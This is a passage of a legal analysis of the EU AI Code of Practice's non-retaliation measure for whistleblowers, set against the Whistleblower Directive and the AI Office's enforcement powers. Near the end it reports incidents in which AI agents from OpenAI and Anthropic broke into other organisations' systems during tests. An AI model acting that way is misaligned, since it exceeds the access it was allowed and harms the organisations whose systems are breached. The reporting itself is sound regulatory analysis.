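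Doubts about Article 87 can explain why the drafters removed the Directive's duties from the commitments in March 2025, but not what changed between March and July, because by then they had already based the non-retaliation promise on Article 55 instead. If non-retaliation can serve as an example of how a company manages systemic risk, the Code could presumably have required it. A lawyer might reply that Article 55(1)(b) doesn't mention employment and that a binding ban on retaliation stretched it too far. The drafters had called their requirement modest, which suggests they knew its legal basis was weak.

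Simplification may also explain the change. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition of the final text, lists ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, down from 16 in the third draft. Commitment II.13 was one of six that stopped being separate commitments. But several of the others kept their force when they moved. Public transparency became Measure 10.2, under which signatories "will publish" summaries where necessary, and notifying the AI Office of the Framework is now part of Commitment 1. So the drafters could have shortened the Code and still written that signatories "will not retaliate".

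The chairs and vice-chairs say little about the last step. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in the chapter as a whole, but do not connect either to Measure 8.3. They also say that whistleblower protection remains a legal gap, which suggests that they wanted more than they felt able to put in the Code, but does not show who or what stopped them.

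### Reactions during the drafting

The best-known criticism came after the third draft. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, said the safeguards had been considerably diluted since the first draft and the whistleblower protections "seemingly stripped back". The third draft had dropped the commitment to set up channels, but it expressly banned retaliation, which the first draft had not. Her description fits the change from the second draft better. Marcus also welcomed stronger wording on independent external assessment and considered the draft significant progress overall.

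Other civil society groups criticized the draft more broadly. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a member of the governance working group and two others, told the AI Office that the third draft was moving away from the spirit of the AI Act, from transparency and from the protection of fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the Code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

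Whistleblower organisations were also pressing companies directly. Blueprint for Free Speech's *AI Companies* announced that the group had joined a campaign for AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. The campaign was not a comment on the drafts, but indicator 6 also gives publication as its example of making a policy readily available.

Industry's published complaints were mostly about workload. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve European digital associations called the third draft an "encouraging" but insufficient step and found its reporting obligations too cumbersome. techUK (2025), a British trade body, wrote that under the third draft providers should establish whistleblowing channels. That was true of the first two drafts, but the third had no such requirement of its own, though it still mentioned internal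 channels in the proposed recital about the Directive and among the signs of a healthy risk culture.

Two papers in the German parliament's lobby register show in more detail what one large company wanted. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* contains five pages of detailed objections. It asks the drafters to make external assessment optional, drop the reporting of near-misses, remove harmful manipulation from the main list of systemic risks and stop prescribing qualifications for internal evaluation teams. It does not mention Commitment II.13.

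Neither paper carries a company's name. A file from the Bundestag (2025) lists the two papers together and has a time stamp of 14:59:27 on 24 September 2025. According to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), a version of Microsoft Deutschland GmbH's register entry expired at that second. Microsoft therefore probably wrote both papers, though the matching time stamp does not prove it.

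The earlier paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, does not mention Commitment 18 either, even though the second draft's version was much more demanding. It criticizes many commitments as too prescriptive or duplicative and asks for leaner measures and KPIs throughout. The six whistleblowing KPIs would have been an obvious target for that request, so the paper's silence on them is weak evidence of support. A company of Microsoft's size already had to follow the Directive in Europe and may have had larger worries.

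This company asked for harmful manipulation to be removed from the main list, but the final Code kept it there. The papers also show no request from the company to change the ban on retaliation, which the drafters then reduced to an example. This counts against the idea that big companies demanded the weaker wording and got it. But the drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft alone and also held workshops for providers, so someone else may well have asked for it.

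## How does the promise compare with protection under the Whistleblower Directive?

A company that signs the Code keeps every whistleblowing duty it already had. Recital (d) of the final Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.) makes Measure 8.3 "without prejudice" to obligations under the Directive, the national laws that implement it and Article 87 of the AI Act, which means those obligations stay as they are. If an engineer in Paris sues over her dismissal, her employer can't defend itself by showing that it ran staff surveys and sent out its policy every year.

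The Directive itself also allows the Code to add to its protections but not to reduce them. Under Article 24 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), no agreement, policy or condition of employment may waive or limit a reporting person's rights, so even a company policy that follows the Code word for word can't do so. Member states may provide more protection than the Directive requires, and companies may promise more.

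### When the Directive began to cover the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act is a single sentence that extends the Directive to infringements of the Act. It sets no start date, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* shows. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date and lists the provisions that start earlier or later. Article 87 is not on that list, so it applies from 2 August 2026.

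The European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. To do so, it rewrites parts of Article 113, but it does not change Article 87 or the general starting date, so the Directive has covered infringements of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Fewer duties can be infringed until the postponed ones apply, but the postponement does not affect the duties of model providers.

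Model providers' duties began to apply a year before Article 87, and during that year the Directive did not, as such, protect an employee who reported a breach of those duties. The gap arose because Article 113 sets start dates by chapter, and Article 87 is in the chapter on monitoring and enforcement, which started later than the chapter on general-purpose models. The legislators could have brought Article 87 forward, as they did with one other article in its chapter, Article 78, which protects companies' trade secrets, among other things, when authorities obtain them.

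When the AI Office launched a reporting channel in November 2025, the Commission warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement by reporting a potential breach of the Act had no legal protection against retaliation (quoted in Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). But according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), some reports about product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security already qualified for protection under other EU laws. So an engineer who reported that a model was leaking users' personal data could probably rely on the Directive, but one who reported a skipped test for biological risks probably could not.

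The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, was more optimistic. It argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the Directive already covered product safety. But Article 2(1)(a) covers only breaches of the laws listed in the Directive's Annex. By the end of 2024, six laws, including the Digital Markets Act, had amended the Directive, but the AI Act had not. Article 2(1)(c) offers a better argument, since it covers breaches relating to the internal market without mentioning the Annex, and the AI Act aims to improve that market. But almost every EU product law has the same aim, and the Annex would have little purpose if that aim were enough to bring a law under the Directive.

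Indicator 7 filled some of the gap for workers at signatories. If a signatory had sued an engineer in spring 2026 for giving test results to the AI Office, it would have acted against the Code's example of a healthy risk culture. The engineer could have pointed this out, but the AI Office started enforcing the Act only on the day Article 87 took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

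People who reported during that year may still have weaker protection. Under Article 6 of the Directive, protection depends on what the person reasonably believed at the time of reporting, including whether the information fell within the Directive's scope. Someone who reported a breach of the AI Act in March 2026 would struggle to show that she reasonably believed it did, because the Commission was telling people the opposite. If her employer demoted her in October, she would have a weaker claim than a colleague who reported the same facts in September. She could report again now, but she would have to connect the demotion to the new report.

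Protection under the Directive may also be delayed in national law, while Indicator 7 does not depend on any national statute. In a guide to the Directive written before Article 87 took effect, Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, warned that some member states might be late in extending their whistleblowing statutes to the AI Act. A statute that copies the Directive's Annex, for instance, might not mention the Act. A worker could answer that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Her employer could reply that Article 87 merely applies a directive, and that the Directive's ban on retaliation is an instruction to governments. The purpose of Article 87 favors the worker's argument, but she might have to go to court to win it.

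### The two texts side by side

The table compares the final Code with the minimum that the Directive requires of every member state.

| Point | Measure 8.3 of the final Code | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | "Any person" with information from work for the signatory | Workers, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, staff of contractors and suppliers, former workers and job applicants (Article 4(1) to (3)); also helpers, colleagues and relatives (Article 4(4)) |
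| What they may report | Systemic risks from the signatory's models | Breaches of EU law in the areas covered (Articles 2 and 5); infringements of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 (Article 87 of the Act) |
| To whom | Competent authorities; it is unclear whether the press counts | The employer (Article 7), a national authority (Article 10), an EU body (Article 6(4)) or, on conditions, the public (Article 15) |
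| Belief required | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true | Reasonable grounds to believe that it is true and within the Directive's scope (Article 6(1)) |
| Retaliation | Any form, with five examples | Any form, including threats and attempts, with 15 groups of examples (Article 19) |
| Internal channels | Active use and appropriate follow-up are an indicator | Compulsory for companies with 50 or more workers (Article 8), with deadlines for replies (Article 9) |
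| Confidentiality | Nothing on the identity of a person who reports | Nobody beyond authorised staff may learn the person's identity without consent, with narrow exceptions (Article 16) |
| Remedies | None | Presumption of retaliation, interim relief, compensation and immunity from liability (Article 21); penalties for those who retaliate (Article 23) |

The Directive is stronger on most rows. The Code's main advantages are in what a person may report and where that person may work.

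### Dangers that break no law

To be protected under the Directive, a person has to report a breach, whereas Indicator 7 requires only a systemic risk. Article 5 defines a breach fairly broadly, including acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. Information about a breach includes reasonable suspicions, and it can concern breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

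Article 55 of the AI Act narrows this difference by making the handling of systemic risk a legal duty. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a systemic-risk model has inadequate cybersecurity, which would violate Article 55. Skipping an evaluation or keeping a serious incident from the AI Office would also violate it. An engineer can often present a serious warning as a failure to assess or mitigate a risk, and she is protected even if she is wrong, provided her belief was reasonable.

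But the Directive may not cover a warning about a danger that involves no breach of the law. Suppose a company tests a model properly and finds that it could slightly help someone make a chemical weapon. The company adds safeguards, and its board accepts the remaining risk and approves the release. An engineer thinks the board has accepted far too much risk. If the company has done everything Article 55 requires, she has no breach to report. Indicator 7 would still cover her report of the danger to a competent authority if the risk is systemic. The Directive would cover it only if she reasonably believed that the safeguards fell short of the law. She may well be able to show that she did, since Article 55 doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough.

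Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive would protect someone who reports a risk that arises solely from a company's internal use of a model, because the AI Act is mainly about models on the EU market. The Code is broader, since Measure 1.1 requires a signatory's Framework to take account of models that the signatory is only developing or using. A risk from an unreleased research model is therefore more clearly a systemic risk under the Code than a breach under the Act. Much the same is true of models that were already on the market in August 2025, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

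The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that legislators protect reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. Its preferred model is New York's whistleblower law, which covers dangers to public health and safety, and its fallback is a definition of catastrophic risk like California's. Indicator 7 takes the same approach, though "systemic risk" is a much narrower category than danger to public health and safety.

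The Directive allows more room for legal mistakes than the promise does. An engineer might report an accurate test result in the reasonable but mistaken belief that it reveals a breach of Article 55 of the AI Act. Article 6 of the Directive protects her because it allows for reasonable mistakes about the Directive's scope as well as about the facts. Indicator 7, read literally, makes no allowance for her mistake if the risk proves too small to be systemic.

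The Directive also covers many reports unrelated to systemic risk. For example, an employee may report that her company published a false summary of its training data, which would infringe Article 53 of the AI Act, or that it breached data protection, consumer or competition law. Indicator 7 covers none of these reports, so a worker who had read only the Code might wrongly conclude that she had no protection.

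Neither text lets people disclose state secrets freely. Article 3 of the Directive leaves the rules on classified information and on legal and medical privilege unchanged. Indicator 7 has no such exception, but a voluntary code can't override criminal law. These limits could matter to staff who test models for governments.

### Staff outside Europe

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American company can therefore infringe the Act through something it does or fails to do entirely in San Francisco, but an engineer who witnesses the infringement there may have no protection under the Directive.

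According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive protects people whose professional relationship is governed by EU law. This includes people who work outside the EU on an EU employment contract and people who work in the EU on a foreign contract, regardless of citizenship. A Californian on a Californian contract does not qualify. The AI Whistleblower Initiative agrees that such a person may report to the AI Office but gets no EU protection against retaliation. Koch founded the Initiative, so the two opinions are not independent, but they are consistent with how the Directive operates through national employment law. French law, for example, doesn't normally govern a dismissal in California.

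Indicator 7, by contrast, has no territorial limit. The rest of the chapter applies wherever the company does the work, so signatories have to evaluate and secure their models in California too. It would be odd if only the example about retaliation stopped at the EU's border, though a signatory might argue that a European code can't have been meant to regulate employment in the United States. Many of the people who build the largest models work there, so this wider reach may be the Code's most useful addition to the Directive. These workers still have to rely on American law for legal protection.

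### Reporting to the AI Office

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can send a report and documents in any EU language, stay anonymous, and use a secure inbox to follow progress and answer questions. According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 working days whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Office is not a "competent authority" under the Directive, because Article 5(14) reserves that term for national authorities. The worker loses little protection as a result, because Article 6(4) protects people who report breaches to EU bodies under the same conditions as people who report to a national authority. Indicator 7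 also uses the term, and the better reading is that it includes the AI Office there.

A company could dispute that reading by using the Directive's definition against the worker. It could argue that, because much of indicator 7 resembles the Directive, "competent authorities" has the same meaning in both and so excludes the AI Office. The argument has some force, but it would mean that the drafters had excluded, without saying so, the body that the third draft named first. It is also hard to reconcile with the current AI Act. Article 75, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" to supervise many AI systems built on a provider's own model.

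People can use the tool to report more than either text protects. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the Office also welcomes information about lawful activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. An engineer who reports such a danger can expect confidentiality. But even if the Office accepts her report, she can't count on the Directive to protect her from retaliation unless she reasonably suspects a breach, or on indicator 7 unless the risk is systemic.

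Writing before the AI Office's tool existed, Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from national authorities, which can pass cases on to EU bodies. Article 6(4) gives people the same protection against retaliation whether they use the tool or a national authority, so the advantage must come from something else. National authorities have a legal duty under Article 16 to keep a reporter's identity confidential, while the AI Office has adopted the Directive's confidentiality standards voluntarily. In some countries, national authorities can also certify that a person qualifies for protection, which could help in court. The Initiative, which advised on the tool's policies, says that three designated staff members receive the reports and that the Office needs the person's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties, but adds that it can't verify how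 this works in practice. On the other hand, the AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and is more likely to understand a report about them, and not every national authority accepts anonymous reports.

Someone with no professional connection to the company can't use the whistleblower tool. An independent researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a public chatbot would have to use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, the complaints tool covers AI systems supervised by the AI Office, so the researcher would have to complain about the chatbot rather than the underlying model.

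### The people around the whistleblower

The promise covers "any person" rather than listing categories as the Directive does, but only if the information comes from work performed for the signatory. That excludes a job applicant who learns something alarming in an interview and a shareholder who hears it from a board member, since neither has done such work. Article 4 of the Directive includes both, at least if they learn of the breach in a work-related context.

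Indicator 7 also protects only the person who makes the disclosure. A company that can't identify the whistleblower, or doesn't dare to dismiss her, may retaliate against a colleague who helped her. Article 4(4) of the Directive extends protection to helpers, and to colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. This matters in AI because safety teams are small and the same few companies employ many of the specialists, so a whistleblower's partner may well work for the same employer.

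The Code may protect testing companies better than the Directive does. Under the Directive, only a human being can be a reporting person, though the protection extends to a business that the person owns or works for. Indicator 7 of the Code refers to "any person", which could include a company. If an evaluation firm told the AI Office in its own name that a signatory's model was dangerous, and the signatory cancelled its contract, the firm could reasonably argue that the cancellation was retaliation under the Code. Under the Directive, the firm would be better protected if one of its employees made the report.

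### Reports that stay inside the company

The biggest gap in indicator 7 is that it doesn't cover a person who tells only her employer. Under Article 6 of the Directive, such a person qualifies for protection just as someone who reports to an authority does. Article 10 lets people go straight to an authority if they prefer. Member states have to encourage internal reporting first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation.

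An engineer who wants this protection should use the company's formal channel. The Directive defines internal reporting broadly, as any oral or written communication within the organisation, but Article 6 protects reports made "in accordance with Article 7", which covers official channels and procedures. A passing remark to a manager might therefore qualify under one national law but not another. A written report through the channel leaves less room for dispute about whether it qualifies, and it starts the company's deadlines for replying.

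The Directive's ban on retaliation in Article 19 has no size limit, so an employee of a 20-person company can report a breach to an authority and have the same protection as an employee of Google. She may lack a proper internal channel, because the duty to set one up applies to companies with 50 or more workers, although member states can extend it to smaller companies if the risks justify it. The stakeholders who feared during the drafting that the Directive would not cover small providers were therefore only partly right.

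The Directive also covers reporting to public authorities, which indicator 6 omits. Article 9 requires companies with internal channels to provide clear and accessible information about reporting to national authorities and, where relevant, to EU bodies. The AI Office is a relevant body for developers of systemic-risk models. A notice that leaves it out could match indicator 6 and still fall short of national law, unless the company gives that information elsewhere. The Code adds an annual reminder, since Article 9 doesn't say how often companies must inform their staff.

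A worker considering going to the press can rely more safely on the Directive than on the disputed word "publishing" in indicator 7. Article 15 protects public disclosure if she has already reported to an authority that then took no appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months. She is also protected if she goes public at once because she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could be irreversible. The same applies if she reasonably fears retaliation for going to the authority, or sees little prospect that it will deal with the breach. An engineer who believes that her company is about to release a model that could help someone start an epidemic would have a strong case for not waiting three months. She would still need to be reporting a breach, and a court would decide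 whether her grounds were reasonable.

### Proof, lawsuits and compensation

Retaliation cases depend heavily on who has to prove what. Under Article 21(5) of the Directive, a worker has to show that she made a report and then suffered harm, such as a dismissal or a bad review. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had duly justified grounds. If a company gives an engineer her first poor review four months after she contacts the AI Office, the Directive requires the company to explain the review. Indicator 7 has no rule on proof, so anyone who accuses the company of breaking its promise has to find evidence of its motives.

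The Directive also requires member states to provide full compensation for the damage a worker suffers, and access to interim relief, which is a temporary order while the case is pending. Interim relief can matter more than the final judgment, because an engineer who wins after three years may find that the model she warned about has been replaced and that her skills are out of date. The Code offers neither compensation nor interim relief. It gives her no claim of her own, and a company could satisfy the AI Office that it had improved its risk culture without paying her anything.

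The Code has a simpler rule on lawsuits than the Directive. Indicator 7 treats legal action as retaliation whether or not the company has a good case. Under Article 21 of the Directive, a worker is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. She can use this defence to have the case dismissed, and member states must penalise companies that bring vexatious proceedings. But if she sends the AI Office 10,000 files when 20 would have shown the breach, the defence may not cover the rest.

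Article 21 also covers how a person may obtain the evidence, which indicator 7 leaves open. She is not liable for acquiring or accessing the information unless doing so was a criminal offence in itself. Copying test results that she is allowed to see at work should normally be safe. Breaking into a colleague's account could be a crime, and national criminal law would then apply even if the files proved her right.

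The Directive limits exit agreements, which the Code doesn't address. Article 24 prevents people from signing away their rights, so a non-disparagement clause can't stop a former employee from reporting a breach of the AI Act to an authority, at least if EU law governs her employment. The clause could still deter her from criticising the company over something lawful. Article 23 also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information, and the Code has no equivalent.

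## Can the AI Office act against a signatory that breaks the promise?

The AI Office can act, but a broken promise is not enough on its own. The Code creates no offence, and the AI Act does not list breaking a voluntary commitment as grounds for the European Commission to fine a model provider. If a signatory dismissed an engineer for writing to the Office, the Office would have to show that the company had also failed in its duties under Article 55 of the Act. Nobody has tested that argument yet, and it is much stronger for some broken promises than for others.

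### From a broken promise to a breach of the law

Article 55(2) requires a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". It refers to adhering rather than signing, so a company that signs the Code and then ignores it is in much the same position as one that never signed.

At this stage, the company loses one way to prove compliance. To fine it, the Commission still has to find an infringement. The duty closest to whistleblowing is in Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources". The Office could argue that a company can't properly assess risks that its staff are afraid to mention. The company could reply that it learns about risks from evaluations, outside testers and incident monitoring, and that Article 55 doesn't mention employment.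 The Office's argument would be far more convincing if staff had been too afraid to report something, such as a bad test result that never reached the board.

Article 55(2) may offer the AI Office a shorter route. It requires providers outside a code to demonstrate alternative means of compliance, so a company that stopped adhering to the Code and had no alternative would arguably infringe that paragraph itself. But a company that has failed on one indicator probably still follows most of the chapter, and it can offer the parts it still follows as its alternative. This route would be more useful against a company that had abandoned Commitment 8 altogether.

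Article 56 of the Act provides for supervision of codes but no penalty for breaking them. The AI Office and the AI Board must regularly monitor whether codes achieve their objectives (European Union, 2024). The Commission may also approve a code through an implementing act, which gives it "general validity within the Union". The European Commission still describes this Code as a voluntary tool. Giving the Code general validity would not change the wording of Measure 8.3, so the seven indicators would remain examples.

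### What the Commission can demand, order and fine

The Act gives most of its enforcement powers to the Commission, which acts through the AI Office. The most useful in a retaliation case is the power to request information. *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documents that a provider draws up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Stan reported when the powers took effect that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing a request.

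Model evaluations are less useful here. *Article 92* allows the Office to test a model, with access to its source code if necessary, when the information it has gathered is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. A test could not show why a company dismissed an engineer, even if it confirmed her concerns about the model. Before asking for access, though, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal testing, safeguards and other procedures, where it could raise Measure 8.3.

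*Article 93* lets the European Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but it does not mention Article 55. To request measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". Since the Code treats governance measures as risk mitigation, the Commission could in theory request a ban on retaliation, but evaluating a model is unlikely to reveal a problem with how managers treat staff. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, which would be a drastic response to a personnel decision.

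A negotiated settlement looks more promising, because Article 93(3) allows the Commission to make commitments binding if a company offers them during a structured dialogue to mitigate a systemic risk. A company that had hidden a dangerous test result might offer to set up a protected reporting channel and not to retaliate against people who use it. If the Commission made that offer binding, non-retaliation would be a legal obligation for that company. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for these cases, lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a company breaks such commitments.

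*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, mishandled a request for information, failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, or refused access to a model. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

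When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to take account of commitments made in codes of practice, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, say that commitments a company has *implemented* may count as a mitigating factor. A signatory that kept most of its promises might therefore pay less, though the one it broke would be unlikely to count in its favour.

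Article 101 could be read to let the Commission raise a fine when a signatory breaks its promise, but the guidelines mention only reducing fines. The Commission has a practical reason not to raise them, because a signatory could then pay more than a company that had promised nothing, and fewer companies would sign.

### Three ways of breaking the promise

A signatory's failure to send its workers the annual notice about its whistleblower policy is the easiest failure to prove, because the company either has a copy of the notice or does not. It is also the weakest basis for a fine, because the company can point to other signs of a healthy risk culture instead. If the company's own Framework promised a notice, the omission would breach Measure 1.2, but the AI Office would still have to explain how it amounted to a failure to mitigate systemic risk.

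The AI Office would probably deal with the missing notice informally. The European Commission says the Office won't necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they don't implement everything immediately, and will help those acting in good faith. That leniency was for the period just after signing, so a company that signed in summer 2025 and still hadn't sent the notice by December 2026 would have a weaker excuse. Even then, the Office would be more likely to send a reminder than impose a fine.

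Dismissing one person who wrote to the Office is much more serious, but harder to prove. The Office knows when it received her letter, but it would have to find out whether her managers knew about the letter and dismissed her because of it. The company might have another explanation, such as a record of poor work or a plan to close her team. Even if the Office proved the motive, the company could blame a single manager. The third draft's Commitment II.13 would have ruled out that reply, because a single act of retaliation would have breached it. A ban on retaliation in the company's Framework would have a similar effect today.

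A single dismissal could still strengthen a case about a different infringement. If the engineer had told the Office about a serious incident that her employer never reported, the failure to report it would infringe Article 55(1)(c) regardless of how the company treated her. If the company dismissed her after she raised the incident internally, the dismissal would help show that managers knew about it, and therefore that the infringement was intentional or at least negligent. The case could lead to a fine without the Office having to decide what Measure 8.3 requires.

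The company could also be fined for its answers, because supplying misleading information is a separate ground for a fine under Article 101. It would have done so if it told the Office that it had dismissed her in a restructuring and its emails showed that there had been no restructuring.

A pattern of dismissals is the most likely of the three to support a finding. If a company dismissed four members of its safety team in 18 months, each soon after they contacted the Office, it could no longer blame one manager, and coincidence would be a poor explanation. The Office would not need to rely on an indicator, because a company that repeatedly punishes staff for raising warnings is plainly not promoting a healthy risk culture. The link to Article 55 is also stronger, because the remaining staff would have good reason to keep the next bad result to themselves.

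Time limits also favour a case about a pattern. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, but for repeated conduct the five years start only when the conduct stops. According to its guidelines, the Commission will use fines from 2 August 2026 against providers that are not fully compliant "on that date". It may therefore be unable to fine a provider for a single dismissal in March 2026, but it could do so for a series that began in March and continued into the autumn. The earlier dismissals could at least serve as evidence of what the company was doing.

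Even if a company retaliated repeatedly, the AI Office would have to infer a breach of Article 55 from how the company treated its staff. It would want evidence that a particular warning had failed to reach the people responsible for the risk. Without that evidence, a cautious regulator might settle for binding commitments from the company.

### What evidence could the Office ask for?

The table shows the most useful records and where each is likely to fall short.

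| Record | What it could show | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's Framework | Whether the company promised an annual notice or a ban on retaliation | May describe risk culture only in general terms |
| Records of processes and key decisions under Measure 10.1 | How the company handled the risk that the worker reported | May treat her dismissal as a personnel matter and leave it out |
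| Anonymous staff surveys | Whether people were afraid to speak, and whether this changed after a dismissal | The company may not have run any, or may have only company-wide averages |
| The whistleblower policy and proof that workers received it | Whether the company told workers about their protection | A good policy does not prove good treatment |
| Performance reviews, emails and dismissal letters | Whether managers' view of the worker changed after her report | The company may dispute that the Office needs them |

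The last row could be the most disputed. Article 91 covers additional information only if it is "necessary" for assessing compliance, and a company might say that a personnel file is unrelated to systemic risk. The Office could answer that the file shows how the company treats information about such risks. The Office would have a stronger claim to the file if the company had promised in its Framework not to retaliate, because the file would then show whether the company had carried out the Framework.

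A clumsy request could also expose a whistleblower. If the Office asks for one engineer's file, her employer will guess who has been talking to the Office. Asking for records of every dismissal and resignation in the safety teams over two years would reveal less, and would also be a better way to find a pattern.

The company under investigation, and its outside lawyers and experts, may later see documents that someone sends to the Office. Once the Commission has issued preliminary findings, the company is entitled to the documents they mention, with confidential information removed. The outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, but they are not allowed to share it with the company. Under the implementing regulation, people who voluntarily supply documents for the proceedings agree to this access. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document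 if disclosure would do too much harm to the person who supplied it. The Commission may well treat a whistleblower's name as confidential, but someone who wants to stay anonymous would be safer leaving it out of the documents.

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no power to search a company's offices or question its employees. The Commission depends on what the company hands over and what people choose to tell it, so a company that punishes those people could damage the AI Office's supervision. This is perhaps the Office's best practical reason to take retaliation seriously.

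The accused company has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs preliminary grounds for finding an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Such an order might stop the release of a model that an engineer had warned about, but it would be hard to use to get her job back. These rules have applied since 10 August 2026, when the regulation entered into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

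### Providers that have not signed

A company that refused to sign, such as Meta, has to show the AI Office that its own measures satisfy the Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest comparing them with the Code's measures. A thorough comparison would have to cover risk culture, because Measure 8.3 does. The company could describe its own whistleblower policy there, or argue that Article 55 doesn't require one.

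If Meta dismissed an engineer for writing to the Office, the legal question would be much the same as for a signatory, namely whether the company had failed to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Office couldn't argue that Meta had departed from a standard it had accepted, but Meta couldn't cite adherence to the rest of the Code as evidence of compliance or as a reason for a lower fine.

A signatory could withdraw from the Code to try to avoid having its conduct compared with its promises, but withdrawing would not remove its duties under Article 55 or undo an earlier breach.

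### Enforcement up to December 2026

Most supervision so far has been private. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Outsiders can't tell whether these dialogues have covered whistleblowing.

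The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has seen the process from their side.

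Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, linked the requests to incidents that summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites, but the Office found them insufficient. In November, the Commission asked further questions about these incidents, as Uuk reported.

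On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings are the stage that can lead to a fine for infringing the Act, so these would be an important test of Article 55.

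No published account of these requests mentions risk culture, whistleblower policies or retaliation. The accounts give only the subjects of the requests, not the full lists of questions, so the Office may still have asked about these topics. The August questions on Article 55 could have included one about Measure 8.3, and a company describing changes to its safety practices in November might have mentioned its reporting channels. But there is no known case of the Office accusing a signatory of breaking its promise to whistleblowers.

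The investigations could still affect whistleblowers, depending on how far the Act's exemption for research activities extends. Some lawyers argue that it puts the summer's incidents beyond the Commission's reach because they happened during testing. The opposing argument is that Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. If the companies win on the exemption, the Office will find it harder to treat a concealed problem in an internal test as an infringement or to build a case on the dismissal of the person who revealed it.

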